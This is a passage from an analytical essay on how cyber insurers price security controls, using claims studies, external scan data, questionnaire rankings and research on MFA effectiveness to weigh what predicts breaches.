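The following calculation is an illustration that mixes datasets, and no insurer has published these prices. In 2025, 1.54% of Coalition's policies had a claim and the average loss was $116,000, as Risk & Insurance reports. The expected loss is therefore 0.0154 × $116,000, or about $1,790 per policy. Suppose that 90% of firms have full MFA, and that firms without it claim 1.44 times as often, a ratio that comes from a different group of firms. Suppose also that a claim costs the same on average either way. If L is the expected loss for a firm with MFA, then

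0.9 × L + 0.1 × 1.44 × L = $1,790

This gives an expected loss (L) of about $1,710 for a firm with MFA and about $2,460 for a firm without it. A firm with MFA should therefore pay only about 4% less than the average price, and a firm without it about 38% more.

The discount is small because nearly every firm qualifies for it, so the average price already reflects MFA. The next table keeps the ratio at 1.44 and changes only the share of firms with the control.

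| Share of firms with the control | Fair price with it, compared with the average | Fair price without it, compared with the average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% below | 3% above |
| 50% | 18% below | 18% above |
| 90% | 4% below | 38% above |
| 99% | 0.4% below | 43% above |

An insurer can advertise a large discount for a security control that few firms have and barely raise anyone else's price, but it can't afford the same discount once most firms have the control. If 90% of firms have MFA and an insurer charges them 25% less than the average price, it would have to charge the rest 3.25 times the average to collect the same total.

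Advertised percentages also depend on the starting price. The expected loss of $1,710 for firms with MFA is 4% below the average but 31% below the $2,460 for firms without it. An insurer could use $2,460 as its list price, advertise 31% off for MFA, and collect the same premiums as one that advertised no discount and added a surcharge for firms without MFA. Readers can therefore learn little about the reward for a control from a claim of "up to 25% off" unless the insurer also discloses what firms without the control pay.

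A nearly universal control therefore supports a surcharge or a refusal better than a discount. If the insurer charged everyone the average, it would undercharge each firm without MFA by about $680. A surcharge would correct this and keep the customer. Refusal makes more sense if the underwriter suspects that the true ratio is well above 1.44, or that a firm still without MFA has other problems the form does not reveal. The insurer would also lose few customers by refusing, because 90% of applicants already comply, although it will come under pressure to relent if rivals accept the other 10%. If only 10% of applicants had a control, refusing the rest would turn away most of the market.

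A minimum requirement doesn't reward firms for exceeding it. If an insurer requires multi-factor authentication, a firm whose employees log in with physical security keys and one that relies on codes sent by text message both pass. With a schedule of several grades, the insurer could charge them different prices if the underwriter knew which method each firm used.

The difference in expected loss between firms with and without MFA is about $750 a year. An insurer that keeps 35% of each premium for expenses and profit, as the flat-rate insurer did, would turn this into a price difference of about $1,150. If the insurer instead added the same dollar amount for expenses to every policy, the price difference would stay at about $750.

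If MFA cost a firm $5 a month per employee in licences, support and lost time (an invented figure), the $750 would cover 12 employees. Among Coalition's customers with revenues below $25 million, 1.21% had a claim and the average loss was $77,000, so the same calculation gives a difference of only about $390, enough for six employees. Customers with revenues above $100 million had a claim rate of 5.72% and an average loss of $268,000, which gives a difference of about $6,500. That is enough for 108 employees, but most companies of that size probably have several times as many. The saving would help pay for MFA but rarely cover the full cost.

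More expensive controls are less likely to pay for themselves through premium savings. Sophos advertises a North Carolina firm that spent $8,467 a year on its MDR service and saved $8,000 on its premium by insuring with Cysurance. At Coalition's maximum credit of 12.5%, a firm would need a premium of almost $68,000 to recover $8,467, but Romanosky and colleagues put average premiums at $10,000–25,000.

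## What outside scans add to the questionnaire

Most of the security factors in insurers' rate schedules depend on what a firm reports about itself. An outside scan gives the underwriter evidence that doesn't come from the firm. It needs no permission, because anyone, including a criminal, can send the same requests to a firm's internet-facing machines. Outsiders have no comparable way to check how a developer trains an AI model. *Can scanning technologies predict claims?* (2023), a study by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, found that 32 of 34 insurers had scan data and 23 used it in underwriting. Few insurers fed it directly into prices, and they were more likely to use it to turn a firm away or impose a sub-limit.

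### From internet addresses to a score

A scanning company first has to work out which machines belong to the applicant. Every machine that outsiders can reach directly has a numerical label called an IP address. IPv4, the older and still dominant system, has room for about 4.3 billion addresses, and a scanner can check them all in roughly 45 minutes, according to Gallagher Re's *Scanning the Horizon* (2024). The newer system, IPv6, has so many that checking them all would take over 300,000 years, so scanners have to look up likely addresses instead. To match addresses to a firm, scanners usually start from the firm's web address, which many insurers have been slow to collect. If the firm has bought a company that still uses its own web address, the scanner may miss everything that company runs.

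Next, the scanner contacts each machine and records which programs answer. Many programs report their name and version, which the scanner can look up in public lists of known flaws. Repeated scans show how quickly the firm installs fixes, which scanning companies call its patching cadence. But version numbers can be missing or misleading. Tajalizadehkhoob, van Goethem and colleagues (2017), in *Herding Vulnerable Cats*, scanned websites at 1,259 hosting providers, the companies that run websites for others. They found that 66% of the control panels they detected hid their version. One Dutch provider wrote its own security fixes without changing the version number, so its software looked more vulnerable than it was.

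Scanning companies add other signs, such as out-of-date browsers that staff use to visit websites, or infected machines that contact servers researchers have set up to catch them. They then grade each kind of sign and combine the grades into a score, but they disagree on how to do this. Gallagher Re compared five companies' rankings of the same insured firms and found large differences. It also found that the overall scores often gave weight to data with little or no value for predicting claims. Many signs also duplicate each other. Gallagher Re tested 22 graded factors and found that most of the scan data added nothing once its model included the rest.

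### What a scan misses

A scan stops at the edge of the network. It can find a VPN's login page, but it usually can't show whether every employee needs a code to get through it, and it is even less likely to show whether the IT team has exempted a few directors. It doesn't reveal who can open which files once inside, or whether anyone is watching for intruders at night. It also can't check the safest backups, because they are the ones nobody can reach from the internet.

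In *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, a review of 18 studies, Woods and Seymour (2024) describe the choice as one between good data about part of the network and poor data about all of it. They also warn that researchers tend to study whatever they can measure, so a shortage of evidence for internal controls does not mean these controls fail.

A scan would probably not have exposed the problem at International Control Services, because the unprotected server sat behind a firewall that did require MFA. Scans are better at finding things the firm has forgotten and so might leave off the questionnaire, such as an old server still connected to the internet.

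### Do bad scores predict claims?

For its 2024 study, Gallagher Re combined scans by the company Bitsight with insurance records for about 62,000 companies in 67 countries. These companies had made just over 1,000 claims above a minimum size. A statistical model ranked the companies by risk. With scan data alone, the fifth ranked riskiest were 3.17 times as likely to claim as the fifth ranked safest. Adding each company's revenue, industry, location and policy limit to the model raised the ratio to 6.93.

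The larger number, a nearly sevenfold difference, has attracted more attention, and some accounts misdescribe it. A model that uses revenue as an input can place a company in the worst fifth largely because the company is big, but Risk & Insurance's *Correlating Cybersecurity Details with Cyber Claims Provides Risk Insights* (2024) attributes the difference to weak security controls.

Even a ratio of 3.17 would matter a great deal to an underwriter. Gallagher Re's model barely distinguished among the best 80% of companies, so this example assumes they all have the same risk. In the invented insurer's portfolio of 1,000 firms and 20 claims, the worst 200 firms would then make about 9 claims and the other 800 about 11. At $150,000 a claim, the expected loss is about $6,600 for a firm in the worst fifth and $2,100 for any other. That difference could justify a large surcharge for the worst firms,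 or a refusal to cover them, even though more than 95% of them would make no claim that year. There would be no basis for a discount when a firm moves from good to excellent, because excellent firms claim about as often as good ones.

Gallagher Re also estimates that dropping the worst fifth would have cut insurers' loss ratios by 16.35%, for example from 60% to about 50%. This result is more informative than the ratio of claims because it accounts for the bigger premiums that big firms already pay. If insurers' prices had fully reflected the risks that the model found, dropping these firms would have left the loss ratio roughly unchanged.

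Marsh McLennan, the parent company of the broker Marsh, has run two similar studies. For Bitsight's *Make better cybersecurity decisions with trusted data analytics*, it compared scan data on 365,000 organisations with incidents that its clients reported between 2018 and 2021. It found 14 measures with a statistically significant link to incidents, and patching cadence had the strongest link of any single practice. The published summary gives no effect sizes, so an underwriter could not use it to set a price.

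The other study, SecurityScorecard's *Reduce cyber risk with the predictive power of security ratings*, covered about 12,000 firms from 2019 to 2021. Marsh McLennan used a rank correlation, which in effect pairs every firm that had an incident with every firm that did not and checks how often the victim had the worse score. Seven factors passed the test, led by the state of the firm's laptops and other devices. SecurityScorecard calls this "strong predictive power", but the test only required a correlation distinguishable from zero, which can still be too weak to change a premium much.

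### How much of this is just size?

Large firms have more machines, so a scanner is more likely to find something wrong with one of them. They also have more staff to deceive and more money to steal. Firms with bad scores could therefore file more claims even if the flaws the scanner found caused none of them.

Figures from the SecurityScorecard study show how big this effect could be. In the study, 1.6% of firms with revenue below $100 million had an incident, compared with 9.9% of those above $1 billion. In a hypothetical sample of 800 of the smaller firms and 200 of the larger ones, 10% of the small firms and 60% of the large ones get a bad score, but within each group the score is unrelated to incidents. The 200 firms with bad scores would have about 13 incidents, a rate of 6.6%. The 800 with good scores would have about 19, a rate of 2.4%. Firms with bad scores would look 2.7 times as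 risky, not far short of Gallagher Re's 3.17, even though the score contained no information about risk beyond firm size.

The real scores do seem to contain more than that. Marsh McLennan found significant factors within three of its four revenue groups, but only noise among firms with revenue of $500 million to $1 billion. Gallagher Re's model also ranked firms better with scan data and company facts together than with either alone. Still, revenue was the best single predictor in both of Gallagher Re's studies.

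In 2024 the second-best predictor of claims was the number of IP addresses a company has. An insurer can only get this number from a scan, and it has surprisingly little correlation with revenue, so it could improve prices. But it measures how much a company has online, not how well the company protects it. A firm might close a few servers it no longer needs, but it can't shed most of its addresses without shrinking the business. Oddly, Gallagher Re also found that companies were more likely to claim if Bitsight's staff had helped to map their networks by hand instead of leaving it to software. An underwriter could profitably charge those companies more, but that wouldn't make anyone safer.

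Woods and Seymour cite the study of hosting providers as further evidence that size matters. Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues counted the websites at each provider that criminals had used for phishing (imitating a trusted site to steal passwords) or for spreading malicious software. The provider's size explained 71% of the variation in both counts. Woods and Seymour report that "tens of security indicators" explained only another 3%. The study actually used 15 indicators, which raised the total to 74% for malicious software but 76% for phishing.

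Security could still have a large effect despite these small increases. The typical provider in the study hosted about 10,000 websites and the largest hosted 33 million, so almost any count will mostly follow size. Among providers of the same size, the model predicted that the best tenth at keeping web applications up to date would have less than a quarter as much phishing as the worst tenth. This comparison matters more than the 3% or 5% to an insurer that already charges by size. However, the study measured abuse of customers' websites, not insurance claims.

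### Remote access and email products

Insurers that run their own scans have also looked at particular products. *Effectiveness of Security Controls* (Seymour and Woods, 2024), a presentation to American insurance regulators, reports Coalition's finding that firms with a certain Cisco firewall and VPN device exposed to the internet were 4.7 times as likely to claim. Firms with exposed remote desktop, which lets someone operate an office computer from elsewhere, were 2.5 times as likely to claim. Coalition's more recent data, described in Help Net Security's *Backup strategies are working, and ransomware gangs are responding with data theft* (2026), linked exposed VPN login pages to three to four times the risk and remote desktop to three to eight times.

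A different kind of number often appears beside these. At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026) attributes 55% of the ransomware claims that began with remote access to devices from one manufacturer, SonicWall. This is a share of claims. To turn it into a relative risk, one has to know what share of all policyholders use SonicWall:

relative risk = (share of claims / share of policyholders) for users ÷ the same ratio for everyone else

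| Share of policyholders with SonicWall | Risk compared with everyone else |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11 times |
| 30% | 2.9 times |
| 55% | the same |
| 70% | about half |

At-Bay made this kind of adjustment in an earlier ranking, which mostly predates the surge in attacks on SonicWall. According to TechRadar's *Even the most complex and advanced business VPN tools could still leave...*, SonicWall users were 5.8 times as likely to suffer ransomware and users of Palo Alto's VPN 5.5 times as likely. Despite these similar risks, Palo Alto accounts for just 3% of the remote-access ransomware claims in the 2026 report. SonicWall's larger share presumably comes partly from its having many more users and partly from attackers shifting their focus to SonicWall.

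Adjusting for popularity does not remove the effect of firm size. At-Bay found that firms running any VPN on their own premises were 3.7 times as likely to suffer ransomware as those with a cloud-based VPN or none. The latter group probably includes many small firms with no office network to connect to. In 2025, At-Bay's largest customers had ransomware claims about 4.5 times as often as its smallest.

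If the VPN accounted for the whole 3.7-fold difference, it would be worth pricing. Assuming a third of Coalition's customers ran their own VPN, its 2025 ransomware figures (claims on 0.32% of policies, at $262,000 a claim) would imply a difference in expected loss of about $1,200 a year, more than the $750 for MFA.

These ratios have an at least plausible technical explanation, since ransomware gangs search the internet for devices with known flaws. From July 2025 a gang called Akira concentrated on SonicWall devices, which were present in 86% of its attacks on At-Bay's customers that year. But a gang may pick a device because it is common, not because it is badly made, and the ratios can change when gangs switch targets. At-Bay (2024) put Cisco's and Citrix's self-managed VPNs at 11 times the risk; At-Bay's *VPNs from Cisco and Citrix Riskiest Products for Ransomware* (2025) put them at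 nearly seven, against a slightly different comparison group. Insurers can also change the ratios. Seymour and Woods point out that once an insurer spots a risky product, it refuses some of the firms that use it or demands extra safeguards from them. The remaining users then claim less often, which makes the product look safer than it is.

The findings on email are more consistent but involve less money. Woods and Seymour cite At-Bay figures from 2023 in which 0.19% of firms running Microsoft's email software on their own servers had a claim, compared with 0.14% for Microsoft's cloud service and 0.07% for Google's. Google's rate more than tripled in 2024 but was still the lowest. Firm size may again explain some of the difference, if smaller firms prefer Google. The average email claim in At-Bay's 2026 report cost $109,000. At the 2023 rates, moving from Microsoft's cloud to Google's would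 therefore have saved a firm about $76 a year in expected losses, which is too little for most firms to switch.

Nearly everyone who publishes such findings has something to sell. Bitsight and SecurityScorecard sell the scores, and Gallagher Re sells insurers a tool built on scan data. Marsh McLennan and Gallagher Re did keep their claims data from the scanning companies, which made it harder for those companies to tune their scores to fit. Woods and Seymour, who is at Coalition, take some comfort from the fact that the evidence favours patching and closing off unneeded services, chores that are hard to turn into a product. (Answers on questionnaires point the same way.)

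At-Bay's reports are less reassuring in this respect. They recommend MDR, which At-Bay sells, and stress that none of its MDR customers had an Akira claim in 2025. The strength of this evidence depends on how many MDR customers At-Bay has. If 0.32% of firms have a ransomware claim each year and Akira accounts for 40% of those claims, we would expect only 1.3 Akira claims a year among 1,000 firms without MDR, and the chance of none would be better than one in four.

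### Scanning during the policy year

A questionnaire describes a firm on the day somebody signs it, but an insurer can repeat a scan all year. Gallagher Re found that a year of scan results predicted claims considerably better than a single scan at the start, probably because a year of results reflects a firm's habits, while a single scan may find the firm up to date by luck.

Repeated scans also let the insurer act between renewals. When someone discovers a flaw in a VPN, the insurer can search its latest results for customers who use that VPN and send them instructions for fixing the flaw. All Coalition's policies include such monitoring and warnings. The customer benefits even without a discount, and the insurer avoids claims it can no longer price for because it has already sold the policy.

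Customers often ignore the warnings. Gallagher Re reported in 2023 that even the most effective programmes got an active response from fewer than 25% of customers. Some firms receive too many alerts, and a small firm may have nobody who understands them. At-Bay has worried about VPN devices on firms' own premises since mid-2023, but VPNs' share of its ransomware claims with a known point of entry rose from 38% that year to 73% in 2025. All ransomware claims became about a fifth more frequent over the same period, so those that began with a VPN became roughly twice as frequent.

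To check internal controls, insurers would need data from inside the firm. Cloud providers such as Microsoft and Google already hold much of it, including which accounts have MFA switched on and who has administrative privileges. With the client's consent, an insurer could read these settings directly instead of taking the officer's word for them. In 2024, Seymour and Woods listed vendor data as a future opportunity, not as something insurers already relied on. The data would cover only the systems that the provider runs, so it would miss a server on the firm's own premises. Firms with poor settings would also be the least willing to share them, so an insurer might have to make access a condition of cover or offer a discount for it.

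## Which reported controls went with fewer claims

Outside scans miss most of the controls inside a firm's network, so evidence about those controls comes mainly from questionnaires. The broker Marsh has clients answer hundreds of questions about their security in a standard self-assessment. Its parent company, Marsh McLennan, also holds records of clients' claims. In 2023, Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* combined the answers with the claims records and ranked the controls.

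### The ranking

The study covered events from November 2020 to November 2021. An event was either a paid claim or a notice of circumstances, in which a firm tells its insurer about an incident that has not caused an insured loss. Of the firms studied, 9.6% had an event, several times the claim rate among Coalition's customers, presumably because the figure includes notices and because Marsh's clients are larger.

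The analysts turned each answer into a yes or a no. Where a firm had picked from a range, they set a threshold, so that for one question about devices only "75% to 100%" counted as yes. They then calculated what they call signal strength:

signal strength = share of "no" firms that had an event / share of "yes" firms that had an event

A value of 2 means firms without the control were twice as likely to have an event, and a value of 1 means the answer made no difference. The analysts considered only controls that should affect how often events happen, so they left out backups, incident response planning and supplier risk.

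The table gives seven of their top ten results. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures, on the assumption that the overall rate of 9.6% holds for the firms answering each question.

| What the firm reports | Signal strength | Firms answering yes | Event rate if yes | Event rate if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools that enforce and reapply system settings (hardening) | 5.58 | 96% | 8% | 45% |
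| Control over administrator rights on employees' computers | 2.92 | 35% | 4% | 12% |
| Advanced endpoint security, a forerunner of EDR | 2.23 | 82% | 8% | 18% |
| Monitoring with alerts for unauthorised access | 2.19 | 88% | 8% | 18% |
| A target of patching high-severity flaws within 7 days | 2.19 | 24% | 5% | 11% |
| Practice phishing emails at least once a year | 1.76 | 89% | 9% | 16% |
| A target of patching critical flaws within 7 days | 1.57 | 53% | 8% | 12% |

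MFA, the control insurers ask for most, missed the top ten.

An underwriter would not want to give discounts in this order. Firms that answered yes to the hardening question had an event rate only about 15% below average, because nearly all firms answered yes. The rate was 55% below average for firms that answered yes on administrator rights and 47% below for those that answered yes on high-severity patching. The hardening question is more useful for deciding which firms to refuse, since the 4% that answered no had about 19% of all events.

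If the figure for administrator rights is correct, it implies a difference of about $1,500 a year, by the same calculation that gave $750 for MFA.

### The 4% who said no

The most striking number in the study rests on very few firms. In an invented sample of 500 firms with the same proportions, 480 answered yes, and 39 of them (8.1%) had an event. Of the 20 that answered no, 9 (45%) had one. The signal strength is 5.5, close to the published figure. The next table changes only the outcomes for the 20 firms that answered no.

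| Events among the 20 firms | Signal strength |
|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1 |
| 7 | 4.3 |
| 9 | 5.5 |
| 11 | 6.8 |
| 13 | 8.0 |

If four more firms had avoided a claim, hardening's figure would have fallen almost to that of administrator rights. In a sample of this size, the 95% confidence interval for hardening runs from about 3 to 10. With 5,000 firms it would narrow to between 4.6 and 6.6, which would support ranking hardening first. Marsh McLennan published neither the number of firms nor any margins of error.

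The question's wording also makes the answers hard to interpret. Its example of a hardening tool is Active Directory group policy, a standard way to control settings on all of a firm's Windows computers at once. A firm could use it to enforce bad settings and still truthfully answer yes. A firm that answers no may have nobody managing its computers, in which case the 45% would mostly reflect badly neglected networks in general rather than the effect of hardening.

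Some of the lower results look odd too. Firms that aimed to patch critical flaws within a week got less apparent benefit than those that aimed to patch the next grade down as quickly. Computer Weekly's *Prioritise automated hardening over traditional cyber controls, says report* suggests that attackers exploit the worst flaws so fast that a week is too long. It may also matter that only 24% of firms set the stricter target. A firm that hurries to fix its second-most-urgent problems probably runs a tight ship in other respects. (Both questions are about the target, incidentally, and not about how long patching really takes.)

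The results for monitoring are stranger. Basic monitoring had a signal strength of 2.19, but a fuller service with round-the-clock staff had only 1.56. Taken literally, these figures imply that the few firms with only the basic service had almost no events. That is more likely to be an accident of small numbers than a reason to drop round-the-clock staff.

### Good management as a hidden cause

Marsh McLennan considered each control separately, and warns readers not to multiply the ratios together because firms that have one control tend to have others. This also makes each ratio hard to interpret. A well-run firm buys more security products, but it also closes old accounts promptly and follows up strange alerts, habits that a questionnaire may not cover. Any product that well-run firms favour will then seem to prevent claims, whether or not it does.

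Suppose 500 of 1,000 firms are well run and have a 4% chance of an event, while the other 500 are badly run and have a 16% chance. A vendor has sold 80% of the well-run firms and 30% of the badly run ones a product that does nothing.

| | Firms | Events | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the product | 400 well run, 150 badly run | 16 + 24 = 40 | 7.3% |
| Without it | 100 well run, 350 badly run | 4 + 56 = 60 | 13.3% |

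The useless product has a signal strength of 1.83, slightly better than practice phishing emails.

An insurer can set prices by a correlation like this, but the correlation may not hold once it does. If the insurer advertises a discount for the product and all the badly run firms buy it, the 900 firms with the product will have 96 events, or 10.7%, while the rate among the 100 without it will still be 4%, so the discount will go to the riskier group. A control that really prevents break-ins keeps some of its value even when careless firms adopt it for the discount, so an insurer that plans to publish its discounts has a financial reason to find out which controls prevent break-ins.

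There are signs of this confounding in the data. Only 16% of educational institutions controlled administrator rights on employees' computers, compared with 35% of all firms. About 18.8% of educational institutions had an event, roughly double the overall rate, which Marsh McLennan attributes to their weaker controls. But universities also have thousands of students bringing their own laptops, and they were no less likely than other organisations to set a seven-day target for fixing high-severity flaws. Some of the 2.92 for administrator rights may reflect which industries have the control, and underwriters already charge by industry.

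*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, a review by Woods and Seymour, reports that 69% of ransomware victims with MFA paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it, although MFA does nothing to restore locked files. Woods and Seymour suggest that firms with MFA are more mature in general and therefore recover better.

### Having a control and using it fully

Marsh McLennan repeated the exercise in 2025 with thousands of organisations and found the controls in wider use. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) reports that the share of firms with EDR rose from 82% to 91%, and the share testing email attachments in an isolated environment from 75% to 83%. It also reports that the share with a target time for patching critical flaws rose from 53% to 89%. But the 53% counted only firms with targets of seven days or less, so the rise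 is exaggerated if the later question allowed longer targets.

An underwriter learns little from a yes once nine in ten firms have a control, and the new study looked more closely at how firms used their controls. Marsh McLennan's press release *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that each additional 25% of workstations and laptops with EDR went with a 10% lower likelihood of a breach. If these reductions compound, full coverage would go with a 34% lower likelihood than no coverage (1 − 0.9⁴). The 2023 figure for endpoint security, 2.23, amounts to a 55% reduction. The two studies classified products differently, but the comparison is a reason to be cautious about the earlier figure.

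The graded result is more useful to an underwriter than a yes-or-no answer. A form with a 75% threshold would treat a firm with EDR on three quarters of its machines like one with EDR on all of them, even though an intruder needs only one unprotected machine to start from.

Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) describes similar findings for other controls. Firms did better if they ran EDR in blocking mode, where the software itself stops suspicious programs. They got more from their monitoring systems if they kept adjusting the rules. For staff training, up-to-date content and realistic phishing tests mattered more than the number of sessions. Automated patching was a strong signal, while relying only on published severity scores to decide what to patch was a weak one.

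These details are harder to check than the presence of a product. An insurer could ask for a report from the EDR software showing how many machines it covers, but it would struggle to tell whether a phishing test was realistic or whether someone had adjusted the monitoring rules sensibly. As more applicants adopt these products, the differences that still predict claims are often ones an applicant can describe favorably without quite lying.

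The most publicised finding was that firms that regularly practised their response to a breach, for example by having managers talk through an imaginary attack, were 13% less likely to have a material cyber event. This is surprising at first, because response planning is for after a break-in. Marsh McLennan thinks the exercises lead firms to improve their other defences. Well-run firms may also just be more likely to hold them. Even if the exercises caused the whole 13% reduction, they would save only about $230 a year on an average expected loss of $1,790, which is less than a day's pay for several managers.

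The rank of response planning is also uncertain. The release on Marsh McLennan's website puts it fifth, behind hardening, EDR, monitoring and training. The version the company sent to a news wire puts it fourth and omits hardening. Risk & Insurance's headline summary lists it first. The study itself is worded more cautiously, and Insurance Portal quotes its statement that quality of implementation "may be as important as" having the controls.

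### What 18 studies have in common

Because one broker's data could mislead in ways that other datasets would not, Woods and Seymour gathered 18 studies, 11 from industry and 7 from universities. They extracted 128 variables with a measured relationship to security outcomes. These outcomes ranged from insurance claims to infected devices, so they grouped similar controls and looked for those that ranked high across studies, rather than averaging the results.

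Managing the attack surface ranked first and patching second. The attack surface is everything an intruder could try to get in through, and a firm can reduce it by closing unneeded connections or retiring old software. In Coalition's claims, firms running software its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely to claim, and those with one unresolved critical flaw were 33% more likely. Academic studies linked open network connections to signs of infection at large American companies. Most of this evidence comes from scans run from outside the firms.

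Attack surface's first-place ranking also depends partly on Marsh McLennan's figure of 5.58 for hardening. The reviewers say readers should not understate this figure, but they don't mention that 96% of firms had answered yes. Without the 5.58, several studies still support attack surface, though its lead over patching looks less secure.

The evidence on severity is thinner. The reviewers cite an IBM study in which secure software development went with the largest reduction in the cost of a breach, followed by employee training and by having and testing a response plan. They also cite a finding by the security companies Arete and Cyentia that ransomware victims with backups were no less likely to pay the ransom than victims without. Victims who were *able to recover* paid in 65% of cases, compared with 84% for the rest, and paid a smaller part of the original demand. The second result is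 close to a tautology, as Woods and Seymour say, but together the two results illustrate why it is a mistake to ask only whether a firm makes backups.

Woods and Seymour conclude that how a firm implements a control seems to matter more than whether the firm has it. They advise governments against requiring particular controls. By the same logic, an insurer should not expect much from a checklist of the controls a firm has.

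Both reviewers have ties to the insurer Coalition. Woods is a lecturer at the University of Edinburgh and a security researcher at Coalition, according to Lawfare's *Daniel Woods*, and Pain and Romanosky list both reviewers under Coalition's name. The article declares no conflict of interest, although Coalition's claims report is among the 18 studies. Coalition's business depends heavily on scanning its customers, and the two top-ranked controls are the ones scans measure best. These ties don't make the ranking wrong, but a reviewer without them might have put more weight on how little researchers have tested many internal controls.

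### Does security prevent incidents, or follow them?

Firms often buy security because they have been attacked. In *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios*, Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues (2026) compared 102 American organisations that disclosed ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020 with 102 others of similar size in the same industries. They counted how many of four core types of security product, including firewalls and endpoint security, each organisation had. Between 2018 and 2022, the average rose from 1.31 to 1.91 among the victims and fell from 1.41 to 1.37 among the others. Someone who looked only at the 2022 figures would see that the victims had more security, and might conclude that having more security makes an attack more likely.

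In 2018, before the attacks, the future victims had almost as many security products as the others. The sample is small and the database records purchases, not how well anyone used the products, but this is what one would expect if owning them made little difference by itself.

Gandal, Moore and colleagues made the most ambitious attempt to get around the problem in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*. They used a compulsory 2020–21 survey of Israeli businesses, which 2,020 firms answered. It listed 20 controls, and the researchers picked out six basic ones: strong passwords, up-to-date systems, two-factor authentication, protection against malicious software, software its maker still supports, and encryption.

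Among firms similar in size, industry and internet use, those with all six controls were about 10 percentage points *more* likely to have had an incident in the past year. Because this comparison made the controls look harmful, the researchers turned to instrumental variables, a method that requires a factor that leads firms to adopt controls but has no other connection with incidents. They used whether a firm had fully implemented security guidance that the Israeli government issued in 2017, well before the incidents in the survey. They compared the 384 firms that had done so with 609 that knew of the guidance but had not fully implemented it.

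Firms that had implemented the guidance were 15.4 points more likely to have all six controls, other things being equal. The published estimates imply that they were also about 5.8 points less likely to have had an incident. If the six controls account for that whole difference, their effect is

5.8 / 15.4 = 0.38, or 38 percentage points

For the riskiest firms, which are large, earn high revenues, sell online and use cloud services, this lowers the model's predicted probability of an incident from 80% to 42%. Woods and Seymour quote these two figures without saying that they apply only to such firms, and readers could easily mistake them for rates that the survey found.

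These estimates are also very uncertain. The 95% interval around the 38-point reduction runs from an 81-point reduction to a 5-point increase. An "incident" was any attack the firm had to handle, including failed attempts. Only about a tenth of the firms with an incident reported any harm, so most of these incidents would never have become insurance claims.

A deeper objection is that Gandal and colleagues treat implementing the guidance, which is more than 140 pages long, as a sign that a firm is vigilant, and a vigilant firm surely does more than adopt six controls. The firms that implemented the guidance also had more of the other controls, and probably paid more attention to all of them. The calculation therefore attributes everything that vigilance achieves to the six controls, which is the same problem as with the useless product. Gandal and colleagues argue that their estimate is if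 anything too low, because some firms may have followed the guidance only after an attack. That is possible, but the two errors would bias the estimate in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. Still, the study makes it hard to believe that security is harmful, as the raw correlation suggests.

### What a better study would need

A better study would record each firm's controls, and how fully the firm uses them, before the year in which the study counts claims. Marsh McLennan's 2023 report does not make clear whether each client filled in its questionnaire before or after its event. The study would also compare firms of the same size and industry whose other controls are similar. This would remove much of the confounding, though not the effect of unmeasured differences in management.

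Only random assignment can control for differences such as how well a firm is run. An insurer could pick half its customers at random, offer them something such as free EDR or help with patching, and compare the claims of the two halves. Well-run firms would be about equally common in both. Woods and Seymour note that none of the 18 studies they reviewed was a randomised trial.

The main obstacle is that claims are rare. Suppose that 2% of customers claim each year and that the free control halves this. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the insurer would need to follow about 2,300 customers in each group for a year, which a large insurer could manage. But customers often ignore what insurers offer them. If only a quarter of those offered the control took it up, claims in their group would fall by an eighth instead of a half, and the insurer would need about 46,000 customers in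 each group. Confirming an effect as small as the 13% for response exercises would take about 43,000 in each group even if everyone took part.

A broker like Marsh might be able to assemble such numbers because it sees claims from many insurers. It would first have to persuade competing insurers to make the same offer and to withhold it for a year from half the customers they hope it would protect.

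## Why multifactor authentication protects accounts better than it predicts claims

Insurers ask about MFA more than any other control, yet it missed the top ten in Marsh McLennan's ranking. But studies of individual accounts find that MFA stops nearly every attempt to use a stolen password. Both results could be right, because insurers pay for break-ins at firms, and a firm has many accounts and many other ways for attackers to get in.

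### Two studies of accounts

Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How Effective Is Multifactor Authentication at Deterring Cyberattacks?*, studied business accounts on Azure Active Directory, the Microsoft service that many firms use for logins. They all worked at Microsoft. Many victims never tell Microsoft about a compromised account, so the researchers had to estimate the total. They borrowed a method that epidemiologists use for things people under-report, such as drug use:

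total compromised accounts = compromises that reviewers confirmed / share of all compromises that reviewers caught

Specialists went through the logs of accounts that had shown suspicious activity between April and September 2022. They confirmed 1,525 compromises among accounts with MFA and 15,195 among accounts without it. Using random samples, the researchers estimated that this review had caught about 2.6% of all compromises among accounts with MFA and 0.21% among the rest. That gives totals of about 59,000 and 7.1 million, or 0.0079% and 1.0071% of accounts. The reduction in risk is therefore

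1 − 0.0079/1.0071 = 99.22%

The result depends partly on those two estimated shares. The published figures imply about 750 million accounts with MFA and 700 million without, so the confirmed compromises alone show a reduction of about 91%. The rest of the reduction comes from the estimate that reviewers missed far more compromises among accounts without MFA. An error in that estimate could change the result by several percentage points, but MFA would still look very effective. The paper's other headline figure is that over 99.99% of accounts with MFA stayed secure, but about 99% of the accounts without MFA did too.

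Meyer and colleagues also ran a tougher test on accounts whose passwords had leaked. In 7,861 accounts with MFA, attackers had definitely tried the leaked password, and MFA stopped 98.6% of these attacks. It failed 1.66% of the time with codes sent by text message and just under 1% with Microsoft's app. Employers that require MFA probably have other good security practices too, but those can hardly explain this result, because the attackers already had the right password.

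Google demands extra proof of identity when a login looks suspicious. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) measured how often known hijackers got past this check in the spring of 2018.

| Extra proof | Phishing attacks stopped | Targeted attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Code from an app | 94% | Too few cases |
| Code sent by text message | 96% | 76% |
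| Prompt to approve on the phone | 99% | 90% |
| Physical security key | 100% | Both of two |

Prompts may do better than text messages because they show where the login is coming from, so the user can notice that someone else is logging in. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, the review by Woods and Seymour, reports that device-based MFA in general stops 94% of phishing and 76% of targeted attacks, but these are the lowest figures among the device-based methods.

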